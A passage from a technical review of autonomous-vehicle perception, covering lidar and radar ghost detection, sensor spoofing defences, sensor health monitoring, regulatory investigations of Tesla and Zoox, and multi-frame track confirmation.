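GRAR finds the glass by combining lidar data with photographs. A vision foundation model (a large image model trained for general use) receives a panoramic photograph, a map of echo strength and a map of how many echoes came from each direction. It outlines the glass. The software then fits flat planes to the lidar points inside the outlines and fills in the missing parts of each pane.

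Next, the software mirrors every point behind a pane to the front and measures the distance d from the mirrored position to the nearest real point. This gives a symmetry score of exp(−d/β), where β sets how much misalignment to tolerate. A second score compares the shape and orientation of the surroundings at both places, such as whether the points form a line, a flat surface or a scattered cloud. The software multiplies the scores, so a point counts as a ghost only if its mirrored position is close to a real point and the surroundings match. Finally, it averages the results over each connected surface so that it doesn't delete only part of a wall.

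On six building scenes, GRAR reached an average F1 score of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the best earlier method. On two street scans, it removed 92.4% of the mirrored points and kept 97.1% of the real ones. It was less reliable around vegetation, because a reflected tree may return only a thin outer layer of points, while the points from the real tree fill a volume.

These results come from stationary surveying scanners. One of them measures every 0.06 degrees, which would put nearly 50 points instead of five on the strip of tyre at 60 m. Shao and colleagues also adjusted several settings to suit the type of scene, and their method assumes flat glass.

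Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost-FWL* that car lidars often cover only 80 to 120 degrees, so the real twin may be out of view. If the pane in the worked example were 10 m away instead of 40 m, at the same angle, the twin would be 48 m to the right and 4 m behind the car, where a forward-facing lidar could not detect it.

### What the full waveform adds

Ikeda and colleagues look for evidence in the echo. An ordinary lidar picks out the strongest peaks in the returning light, converts them into points and discards everything else. A full-waveform lidar records how the brightness changes over time in each direction, including the height and width of every peak and the weaker peaks before and after it. A pulse that reflects off glass on its way to a person can leave a small peak from the glass and a later one from the person.

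Their sensor records 512 by 400 directions, each with up to 700 time steps of about a nanosecond. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond but has to go out and back, so each step corresponds to 15 cm of range and 700 steps cover about 105 m. Commercial lidars do not normally output this data, so the team had to extract it from the sensor's internal electronics.

The Ghost-FWL dataset contains 24,412 labelled frames from four indoor and six outdoor scenes, with 7.5 billion labelled peaks. To label them, Ikeda and colleagues built a 3D map of each scene with another lidar, removed the ghosts from it and marked the glass by hand. A peak within 0.5 m of a mapped surface counts as an object, and a peak behind the glass that is farther than that from any mapped surface counts as a ghost. The other two classes are glass and noise.

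A neural network was first trained on 8,933 unlabelled frames to reconstruct each input after 70% of it was hidden, including the position, height and width of the peaks. A classifier was then trained on the labelled frames. The classifier found 75.1% of the ghost peaks in three scenes that were absent from training.

For a more practical test, the team recorded people near glass and ran a standard object detector on the point clouds. The detector labelled 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians when ordinary processing kept the three strongest peaks, and 75.8% when it kept the two strongest. After ghost removal, the figure fell to 1.34%.

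This is a large improvement, but the test had only 102 frames from four scenes, one of them outdoors, and the data come from clear weather. The measure also counts only false pedestrians, so it would not show whether the filter deleted real people too. The system is also slow. It processes 2.35 full frames a second on a workstation graphics card, so a car at 20 m/s travels 8.5 m between results.

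### Radar ghosts

Radar has its own artefacts. A bridge 5 m above the sensor and 60 m away is less than 5 degrees above the horizontal, and many car radars measure height too coarsely to distinguish it from a stopped vehicle. As the car approaches, the bridge rises out of the beam and its echo fades, while the echo from a real obstacle generally gets stronger. But the angle is still only 7 degrees at 40 m, when the car must begin to brake. A metal cover can also return a strong echo, even when it is flush with the road. Since bridges and covers stay in place, a map can list them.

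Interference from another radar usually raises the background noise and hides weak objects. It creates a distinct false object only if the two transmissions match closely. One countermeasure is to change frequency at random. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists a radar called BlueFMCW that does this to resist both interference and spoofing.

Multipath echoes are the radar equivalent of lidar ghosts. They are more common because a radar illuminates a wide area, so a signal can leave in one direction and return from another, whereas a lidar sends and receives along one narrow beam. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes a signal can take between a radar, an object and a reflecting wall. For the two routes with one wall reflection, the measured range and closing speed are each the average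 of the values for the direct route and the route that uses the wall both ways.

Suppose a vehicle has stopped 45 m ahead and a long wall runs parallel to the road, 30 m to the left. The vehicle's mirror image is 45 m ahead and 60 m to the left, at a distance of 75 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s would measure the following:

| Route of the signal | Leaves at | Returns from | Apparent range | Closing speed |
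|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0° | 0° | 45 m | 20 m/s |
| Wall, vehicle | 53° | 0° | 60 m | 16 m/s |
| Vehicle, wall | 0° | 53° | 60 m | 16 m/s |
| Wall, vehicle, wall | 53° | 53° | 75 m | 12 m/s |

The second row is a ghost in the car's own lane, 60 m ahead, even though there is no reflector between the car and that point. If the software has established that the object is stationary, it can identify the ghost by its closing speed, because a stationary object straight ahead should approach at 20 m/s. Otherwise, the ghost could pass for a vehicle driving away at 4 m/s. If the real vehicle were moving at the same speed as the car, all four closing speeds would be zero and Doppler would not help.

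Another test compares the signal's directions of departure and arrival. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026) presents a method called TIGRE, which uses a radar with several transmitting and receiving antennas to estimate a grid in which each entry is the signal strength for one pair of directions. A direct echo departs and arrives at the same angle, so it lies on the grid's diagonal, and any echo off the diagonal must be a ghost.

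Noise can produce false entries anywhere in the grid, so TIGRE uses the fact that a ghost with one wall reflection shares one of its angles with a real object. The method adds a penalty to each entry:

penalty = λ|X_gq|² / (|X_gg|² + |X_qq|² + ε)

Here g and q are the two directions, X_gg and X_qq are the direct echoes from them, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there is an object of strength 1 at 0° but nothing at 20° or 53°. The penalty factor is about 1 for a ghost between 0° and 53°, but 100 for one between 20° and 53°. The calculation therefore suppresses ghosts when neither direction contains a real object.

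In simulations with one object and two ghosts, TIGRE's average squared error was 0.59, compared with 4.58 for the earlier method MP-IAA. With three objects and six ghosts, the errors were 1.57 and 5.62. Much of the gain came from a better starting estimate, which assumes there are no ghosts. With a random start, the error for one object was 3.06.

Kweon and Monga did not test TIGRE on road data, and TIGRE took 1.2 to 2.1 seconds per estimate, longer than the car has for its whole diagnosis. Comparing angles also misses the ghost in the last row of the table, because its signal leaves and returns at 53°, as it would for a real object. Kweon and Monga exclude such echoes because they are usually weaker or easy to recognise by their greater distance.

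Deleting a ghost after identifying it may waste information. Ding and colleagues note that a reflection can be the only evidence of an object hidden behind another, and their tracker estimates the positions of objects and reflectors together. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost Points Matter*, also used ghosts to locate objects, with a roadside radar in tunnels. Their software uses a model of the tunnel's shape to trace each ghost back along its possible reflections and move it to the most likely position on the road. The system achieved an F1 score of 91.5% in a public tunnel and remained above 91% in tests with a car completely hidden behind a truck. A car on an open road rarely has such an accurate model of the surfaces around it.

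### Deliberately false or hidden objects

An attacker can add false objects to the data or remove real ones. According to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024), researchers tested nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both early and later generations.

Evidence from moving vehicles is more limited. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, hid objects from a test vehicle's lidar at 5 km/h, a speed they chose to avoid damaging the facilities. They tested on a closed private road, only at night, with a human driver. The same team also demonstrated attacks on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. The experiments show that the attacks can work outside a laboratory, but not how often they would succeed in ordinary traffic.

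Larger comparisons rely on simulation. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added false vehicles to real driving recordings, or removed the lidar points of real vehicles, and ran nine lidar-based detectors on the altered recordings. In the hardest test with a false parked vehicle, the detectors detected it as a vehicle in 32% to 54% of cases. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the false detections had a confidence above 0.7, so a simple confidence threshold would not remove them.

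Detectors that did better on normal data tended to be better at finding hidden vehicles but worse at rejecting false ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common training technique, copying objects from one scene and pasting them into another. Pasted objects can violate the rules of occlusion, much as injected ones do, so the detector learns to accept them. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The scoring also affects the comparison, because a predicted box counted as a detection only if it overlapped the target by at least 70%. A less accurate box was therefore scored as a miss for a hidden vehicle but as a successful rejection for a false one.

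Checking for physical consistency can expose some of these attacks. A solid object blocks the beams that hit it, so it should leave a shadow in the point cloud. Real points directly behind a supposed vehicle suggest that the vehicle is false. An attack that hides a vehicle by suppressing all echoes from its direction leaves a gap in the point cloud, whereas if the vehicle had really driven away, the lidar would detect the road and buildings behind it. Open sky and very dark surfaces can also return nothing, so a gap is not proof of an attack.

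False points from jamming are harder to identify. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation (2026)* describes an attack that turns the scan into almost random noise. The scan is obviously abnormal, but the individual false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The proposed remedy is again the full waveform, which may preserve traces of the real echoes.

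False points from mirrors pass many consistency checks because they come from the lidar's own pulses. Bouferroum and colleagues analysed nine recordings in which a car at about 8 km/h passed a roadside mirror that created a phantom vehicle. One standard detector gave the phantom a confidence of up to 0.705, about the same as its median for real objects (0.70). Two older defences, CARLO (which checks for violations of free space and occlusion) and ADoPT (which checks for inconsistencies over time), missed all 191 phantoms in the comparison. A third, Shadow-Catcher, which checks for missing shadows, could not separate the phantoms from real vehicles.

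MirrorGuard uses three properties of a reflection instead:

- The line of sight to every phantom point crosses the mirror.
- The mirror is opaque, so a point that appears behind it cannot come from a direct echo.
- The pulse reflects off the mirror twice, which makes the phantom dim. A mirror that reflects 40% of the light would reduce the echo to 0.4², or 16%.

The software looks for large, flat, upright surfaces, finds groups of points behind them and removes a group if the evidence persists over several sweeps. It removed 96.31% of the phantom points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were phantoms. Without the brightness test, it found only 89.2% of the phantom points. Real objects can be visible behind a window, so the opacity test would not work there and GRAR has to search for a twin.

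In simulated drives without MirrorGuard, the car stopped for the phantom every time and was hit from behind in every run with a car following it. With MirrorGuard, there were no stops or collisions. However, points behind a suspected mirror reach the driving software 0.73 s after the scan, which would still be a problem at higher speeds. At 20 m/s, a car travels almost 15 m in that time, and the delay uses most of the second available for diagnosis. In simulation at 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed some phantoms that were in view for only three sweeps, because it needs at least four. It also assumes that the mirror is flat and stationary. All nine real recordings used the same type of sensor.

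Similar checks apply to radar deception. To look real, a false echo must have a plausible range and Doppler speed at the same time. If the measured speed is 20 m/s but the range shrinks by only 1 m in a tenth of a second, instead of 2 m, the measurements are inconsistent. An attacker who controls both can make them match, so consistency doesn't prove that the object is real.

An attacker can fool a camera by projecting a picture of a person or a sign onto the road or a wall. A projector can only add light, so no part of the picture can be darker than the surface was before. The picture is also flat, so a person projected onto the road looks stretched as the viewing angle changes, and the lidar still measures bare asphalt. This disagreement between camera and lidar is useful evidence, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) warns that the two also disagree for harmless reasons, such as poor light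 or an obstruction.

An attacker with access to the car's internal network can change the list of objects without touching the sensors. Schäufler's *Anomaly detection of attacks on LIDAR based automotive perception systems* tests a prototype that compares each listed object with the raw lidar points. The prototype draws a rectangle around the nearby points and measures how much it overlaps with the reported object's rectangle. Repeated poor overlap raises the suspicion that the object is false.

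The prototype flagged a fabricated car until the car was a few metres away. At that distance, points from the road surface began to fall inside the rectangle and made the car seem real. The prototype also gave a real car a poor score at long range, because the lidar had measured only its rear end. The cluster at 60 m would pass this check because it is present in the raw scan, but passing rules out only tampering with the object list.

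## Checking whether the sensor can see properly

Artefacts occur even in working sensors, so the car also has to check whether its sensors are working. It does this with a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the perception system during operation. The monitor runs continuously, so its latest results are already available when the cluster appears at 60 m and take up none of the one second the car has for diagnosis.

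In degraded visibility, glare, fog, smoke, dust or dirt keeps a working sensor from seeing as far or as clearly as it should. TuSimple's *Perception Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patent text, divides camera anomalies into three groups: lens anomalies (such as water, dirt or overexposure), environment anomalies (unfamiliar changes in the surroundings) and object anomalies (unknown objects). These groups separate a dirty lens from a strange object, but they don't cover a wrong timestamp, and fog fits them only loosely. A full set of health checks therefore starts with the electronics, then covers the lens and finally the air in front of it.

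### Power, temperature and self-test

The simplest check compares a sensor's supply voltage, current and internal temperature with the manufacturer's limits. Many sensors also test themselves with a known signal. A lidar can measure the strength of each outgoing pulse with a small photodiode. It can also briefly stop firing while its receiver stays on, and any signal it detects during that time must be noise or interference.

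A self-test's limits have to suit the task. For an object wider than the laser beam, the echo weakens with the square of the distance, so the maximum range varies with the square root of the laser's power. If a new lidar can just detect a dark rubber tyre at 70 m, losing 36% of its laser power cuts that range to 56 m. A self-test that fails the laser only when its power has fallen by half would pass this lidar, even though it could no longer detect the tyre at 60 m.

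A self-test checks only the parts its signal passes through. A photodiode inside the housing will not detect mud on the outside of the window, and a lidar with no electrical faults may still be pointing in the wrong direction.

### Missing frames and wrong timestamps

The lidar should deliver a sweep every 100 ms. The monitor measures the time since the last sweep and checks the frame counter, which skips a number when a frame goes missing. If the time limit is 150 ms, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 3 m after the last sweep before the monitor reports that the lidar has stopped. A shorter limit would detect the failure sooner but would also cause false alarms from harmless network delays.

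A frozen camera can pass this check by repeatedly sending the same picture on time. Electronic noise makes any two real pictures slightly different, so two identical ones in a row indicate a fault. A missing sensor is also easy to overlook after the software has merged data from several sensors. Autoware, an open-source driving system, attaches a message to its merged lidar data that records whether the merge succeeded and describes the data from each lidar. Without such a record, an area that only the failed lidar covers could look like empty road.

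To check timestamps, the monitor compares each sensor's clock with the car's main clock. The tolerance depends on how fast the view changes. If the car is turning at 10 degrees a second, a timing error of 50 ms rotates the lidar points by half a degree relative to the picture. At 60 m, this shifts them by 52 cm, or 16 pixels, which is more than half the width of the strip of tyre. The software might then search the wrong patch of the picture and conclude that the camera detects nothing there. To keep the shift below 10 cm, the clocks must agree to within about 10 ms.

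Timestamps can be wrong even when the clocks agree. If the camera stamps each picture when it sends it rather than when it takes it, every stamp is late by the processing time. Comparing the rotation visible in the pictures with the car's gyroscope readings can reveal this delay if it is constant, but only while the car is turning.

### Dead and stuck pixels

A dead pixel stays dark, and a stuck pixel keeps some other fixed value. The monitor can record how much each pixel varies over, say, 1,000 frames and flag any that barely change while their neighbours do. The threshold for flagging a pixel must be strict because the camera has about two million pixels, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag about two good pixels per check. Isolated defects do little harm, since camera software usually fills them in from neighbouring pixels. To hide the strip of tyre, a defect would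 have to cover most of a patch 28 pixels by 6.

The equivalent lidar fault matters more here because the cluster is a single row of points. Many spinning lidars have a separate laser and detector for each row, so one faulty detector could have produced the whole cluster. If that detector also reports far more stray points than the detectors for the rows above and below, the cluster becomes less credible. But if heat or age weakens every detector equally, comparing neighbours won't reveal the problem.

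### Blocked lenses and windows

Dirt on a camera lens usually appears as a blurred or dark patch. Bajpayee describes ClearSightNet, an early NVIDIA network for finding such patches, which took 0.7 to 1.3 ms per frame on the company's Xavier computer. It estimates the fraction of each image affected by occlusion or reduced visibility. The car can use this estimate to prevent automated driving from starting, prompt the driver to clean the lens or windscreen, or give less weight to the camera's data.

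For lidar, a monitor can detect when directions that normally return an echo stop returning one. By default, Autoware reports an error when the blocked share of the area exceeds 10% for 50 consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, that takes five seconds, during which the car travels 100 m. This delay is reasonable for leaves or dried mud, and it prevents alarms about brief gaps in the data. But if mud splashed onto the window just before the cluster appeared, the alarm would come too late.

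A limit on area also doesn't account for where the dirt is. A lane 3.5 m wide spans 3.3 degrees at 60 m, or less than 6% of the width of the example camera's view. With a 10% limit, a smear running the full height of the picture could hide the lane at that distance without causing an alarm. The monitor should therefore apply a stricter limit to the part of the picture that contains the road ahead.

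Autoware can also check for dust. According to Autoware's *blockage diag*, it divides the dusty area by the area where beams usually return from the ground. Missing ground echoes don't always indicate dust, because wet asphalt can also reflect beams away from the sensor. A thin film of dirt may weaken echoes without removing them. Autoware's *point cloud* lists the blockage check among the modules the default pipeline does not use, so a developer has to add it.

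### Alignment between sensors

To check alignment, the monitor projects the lidar points into the camera picture and measures how far the lidar edges of poles, signs and buildings are from the same edges in the picture. An offset of six pixels corresponds to 0.19 degrees, or 20 cm at 60 m. That is as much as the tyre's height, so the limit should be no more than about 0.2 degrees.

A vertical error could make the road itself look like an obstacle. If the lidar points 0.2 degrees lower than the software assumes, the road surface 60 m away appears 21 cm too high, about the height of the strip of tyre. But the road on either side would also appear too high, so this fault does not explain a small, isolated cluster.

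Patsnap describes a General Motors patent for checking alignment before a car resumes automated driving. The software repeats the alignment calculation after adding random rotations to the starting values, which helps reveal whether the result depends on those values. The car resumes automated driving only when a confidence measure confirms the result.

The check needs distinct edges, and an empty road has few. It also compares the sensors only with each other, so it can't detect a bend in their shared bracket that leaves them aligned but pointing the wrong way.

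### Estimated visible range

Fog, smoke and dust multiply the difference in brightness between an object and the road behind it by exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β measures how dense the fog is. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. If visibility is 150 m, β is 0.02 per metre and 30% of the difference in brightness remains at 60 m. A white lane marking would still stand out, but a strip of dark rubber might not. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so if the fog weakens infrared as much as visible light, the echo from 60 m falls to about 9% of its normal strength.

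The software can estimate the visible range from the farthest lane marking in the picture or the farthest lidar echo from the road. The range the car needs depends on its speed. At 20 m/s, the example car needs about 60 m to diagnose a detection and stop. With a visible range of 30 m, it would have to slow to 12.7 m/s (46 km/h) to have the same time for diagnosis and still be able to stop.

An estimate of visible range based on white markings overstates how far away a dark tyre can be seen. It also covers only the air that the car is already looking through, so it may give little warning of a dense bank of smoke farther on. On a stretch of road with no markings or other landmarks, the software may wrongly estimate a short visible range because there is too little to see.

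### Distinguishing a broken sensor from poor visibility

The pattern of results across several checks often separates a defect from degraded visibility, though no single check does. In fog, the self-tests pass, nearby objects stay sharp while distant ones fade, and every camera facing that way is affected. Dirt on the lens blurs the same patch of the picture at all distances, whereas glare vanishes in the shade and moves across the picture as the car turns. A defect is more likely if one sensor has electrical or timing errors that persist in clear air after cleaning.

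TIER IV's *Evaluate LiDAR diagnostics* describes a test tool for Autoware that similarly evaluates the check for poor visibility in fog or rain separately from the check for leaves or other objects on the lidar. The distinction matters because a car can clean a leaf off the sensor but has to adapt its driving to fog.

A sensor can pass every check and still be wrong. EVKX's *Calibration, Cleaning and Sensor Health* notes that a sensor may produce plausible but wrong data, and that one obstruction may affect several sensors. If the example car passes all its checks on a clear day, a lidar defect becomes less likely, but an unfamiliar object and a ghost remain possible, and the camera could still have missed a dark strip of tyre.

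### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

A visibility monitor is useful only if it reacts in time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating this problem since October 2024 in Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires a driver to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

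NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver in time. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which is when the driver most needed a warning.

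The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the update would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

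NHTSA then moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated one, and planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them, and the car may be able to compensate for bright light by adjusting the exposure. For conditions in which FSD hands control back to the driver, the letter asks for the time between:

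- the obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising it;
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- initial detection and any alert to the driver;
- the alert and disengagement.

For each crash, NHTSA also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the moment the car detected the crash. These intervals would show whether the system recognised the problem late or recognised it early but delayed the warning.

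Suppose the system takes 1 s to recognise a cloud of dust and another 0.5 s to alert the driver, who needs 2.5 s to look up and start braking. At 20 m/s, the car travels 80 m in those four seconds and needs another 33 m to stop. It will hit a stationary vehicle that was less than 113 m ahead when the dust came into view.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. The agency requested the thresholds and error counts for two versions of the detection software, and details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unneeded braking. Tesla must report whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

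FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla requires FSD drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In a 2025 message to Tesla, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, said the company's public statements conflict with its owner's manuals, which require hands on the wheel. The July letter lists examples, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

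Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency extended the deadline for eight of them, including the data on individual crashes, to 23 September. The deadline for the four general time intervals did not change. As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not announced a finding or a recall.

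### Snow on the cameras and smoke on the road

Another investigation of Tesla concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets a user move a car through a car park by phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The system did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. The users did not stop the cars, although the app's camera view showed the obstruction.

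Tesla released two updates on 15 January 2025 to improve blockage detection, followed by two more on 20 and 30 January. The later pair reduced false negatives, in which the system failed to detect that snow or condensation was blocking a camera. NHTSA's summary has no figures for the improvement, or for how often the new software wrongly reports a clear camera as blocked. The agency closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. Across millions of sessions, it had counted 97 crashes, most of them unrelated to snow, and no injuries. It added that closing the case did not mean there was no safety defect.

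Smoke caused a recall at Zoox, which operates driverless robotaxis. On 20 June 2026, one of its vehicles, which was unoccupied, entered a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed, and first responders then put out cones. Nobody was injured, and Zoox found no similar event in its records.

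Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 vehicles that had run the software on public roads since 23 April. It describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. By its original filing on 8 July, Zoox had taken temporary measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires, and it released a software update to the fleet on 15 July. Neither filing explains why the software failed or how the update recognises smoke, so it is unclear whether the vehicle overestimated how far it could see or recognised the smoke but did not treat it as a reason to stay away.

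## Testing the detection against time and motion

A single lidar sweep provides little evidence of whether a point is real. Later sweeps provide more, because a real object should keep appearing in positions that fit the car's movement.

### Confirmation over several frames

Trackers commonly use an M-of-N rule, under which the software confirms an object only after detecting it in at least M of N consecutive frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) calls this the standard model for starting tracks and uses three detections in four scans. If p is the chance of a detection in one frame and the frames are independent, the chance of passing a 3-of-5 rule is

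10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five detections. A random false detection that occurs at a given place in 1% of frames passes about once in 100,000 windows of five frames. A real object that the sensor detects in 90% of frames passes 99.1% of the time.

| Rule | False detection, 1% of frames | Real object, visible in 90% of frames | Real object, visible in 60% of frames | Time at ten frames a second |
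|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 81.0% | 36.0% | 0.2 s |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 72.9% | 21.6% | 0.3 s |
| 3 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 0.4 s |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 0.5 s |
| 5 of 10 | 1 in 41 million | 99.99% | 83.4% | 1.0 s |

Five sweeps take half of the one second the car has for diagnosis. A clear object is detected in all of the first three sweeps 72.9% of the time, which is enough to pass a 3-of-5 rule early. A faint strip of tyre might be visible in only 60% of sweeps, and then it fails the rule almost a third of the time. A 5-of-10 rule accepts more real objects and rejects more false ones, but it takes the whole second.

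The one-in-100,000 figure applies to a single place. If a false cluster could appear at 100 places in the lane, about 35 windows would pass the test in an hour of 36,000 sweeps. Neighbouring windows overlap, so there would be somewhat fewer separate false alarms.

Average confirmation times can be misleading. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) reports the mean time to confirmation along with the probabilities of confirming real and false tracks, and it calculates the mean only from runs in which confirmation occurs. By that measure, the 3-of-5 rule takes an average of 3.3 frames to confirm the clear object and 4.0 to confirm the faint one. This small difference does not reflect the 32% of cases in which the faint object is not confirmed.

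The rule's delay also depends on the frame rate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose object detectors process about 30 frames a second while its 3D map updates about twice a second. Five frames would take 0.17 s in the detectors and 2.5 s in the map. But a higher frame rate doesn't provide proportionally more evidence, because successive frames are not independent.

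### Errors that repeat

The calculation for false detections assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a persistent defect violates this assumption. If a worn lidar detector adds the same false points in 90% of sweeps, they pass the 3-of-5 rule 99.1% of the time, as often as a real object detected at the same rate. Waiting for ten sweeps makes the problem worse, raising the figure to 99.99%.

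Even a modest tendency to repeat makes runs of false detections much more likely. Suppose a false detection starts in 1% of frames and, once it has appeared in one frame, has a 50% chance of appearing in the next. The chance of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, compared with one in a million if the frames were independent. Mirror ghosts and plumes of steam can persist like this while the sensor works normally.

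Independent false detections can also look like a track if there are enough of them. *A linear algorithm for multi-target tracking in the context of possibility theory* (2018) simulates an object on a 20 m line with an average of ten false detections per time step. That is one every 2 m on average, so a 1 m wide search area around a predicted position contains at least one false detection 39% of the time. At that density, false detections are likely to form consistent paths over at least a few steps.

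### Movement through the sensor's view

Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the picture, while a stationary object outside shifts across the picture as the car moves. For example, a post 60 m ahead and 3 m to the right of the car's path has a bearing of 2.9 degrees. Half a second later, it is 50 m ahead at a bearing of 3.4 degrees, and its image in the example camera has moved about 17 pixels.

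An object on a collision course can also stay still in the picture, so software that dismissed every motionless patch as dirt would ignore some of the most dangerous objects. Something straight ahead at the height of the camera keeps a bearing of zero until the car hits it. A moving object can keep a constant bearing too. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and a cyclist 60 m ahead and 15 m to the right is crossing towards its path at 5 m/s. After one second the cyclist is 40 m ahead and 10 m to the right. The bearing is 14 degrees at both moments, and after three seconds they collide. Sailors treat a constant bearing as a warning of collision for this reason.

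The remedy is to check whether the image grows. Its width is inversely proportional to distance, so a strip of tyre 28 pixels wide at 60 m is 33 pixels wide at 50 m, while a spot of dirt stays the same size. Dividing the width by its rate of growth also gives the time to collision, which is three seconds at 60 m, without measuring distance. The image grows by only about one pixel in a tenth of a second, so the software has to compare frames farther apart, which it can do during the half second it already uses for confirmation.

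A vehicle ahead that travels at exactly the car's speed stays the same size and in the same place in the picture, as dirt would. Turning the car can distinguish the two, because a one-degree turn shifts distant objects near the centre of the example picture by about 29 pixels but does not move the dirt.

The camera does not detect the cluster in the running example, so the software has to apply the motion test to the lidar data. The distance to a stationary object should fall by 2 m per sweep. A fault that produced an echo with a fixed delay would keep the cluster at 60 m, as if it were moving ahead of the car at 20 m/s, which is plausible for a vehicle but not for a strip of tyre.

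An object on the road should also appear lower in the scan as the car approaches. For a lidar mounted 1.8 m above the road, an object lying on the asphalt is 1.7 degrees below the horizontal at 60 m and 2.1 degrees at 50 m. If the rows of the scan are 0.2 degrees apart, the echoes should move down by one or two rows. In a lidar with a separate detector for each row, a different detector then picks up the object, so a single worn detector can't explain the echoes. If the points stay in one row, a defect becomes more likely. The software must first correct for the car's pitching, because a bump or light braking could tilt the lidar enough to cancel the shift.

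None of these checks exposes the ghost of a parked vehicle in a fixed window, which also stays at one point on the map.

### The probability that a track exists

An M-of-N rule gives every missed frame the same weight, although a miss says more about an object that is easy to detect. Many trackers therefore calculate the probability r that a track corresponds to a real object. Let P_D be the chance of detecting a real object in one frame, and P_F the chance of a false detection at the predicted place. After a detection, the new probability is

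r′ = r P_D / [r P_D + (1 − r) P_F]

and after a miss it is approximately

r′ = r(1 − P_D) / [1 − r + r(1 − P_D)]

In *An Implementation of the Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Trajectory Filter via Dual Decomposition* (2018), the denominator of the second formula is the likelihood of a miss. It includes both the case where no object exists and the case where one exists but the sensor failed to detect it.

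Suppose the software gives the cluster a 1% chance of being real before counting any detections, with P_D = 0.9 and P_F = 0.01. One detection raises the probability to 48%, and a second raises it to 98.8%. Three misses in a row would then reduce it to 8%. For a faint object with P_D = 0.6, three misses would reduce the probability from 98.8% to only 84%.

In *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023), the tracker confirms a new track when this probability exceeds an upper limit and ends a confirmed one when it falls below a lower limit. Before each update, the tracker allows for the chance that the object has disappeared since the last frame. It keeps a vanished track as tentative for a set time and continues to predict its position in case the object reappears. Simpler trackers count missed detections instead. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) describes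 the usual practice as ending a track after two time steps without a measurement, and *SWTrack* (2024) starts a track after two observations and deletes it after four frames without one.

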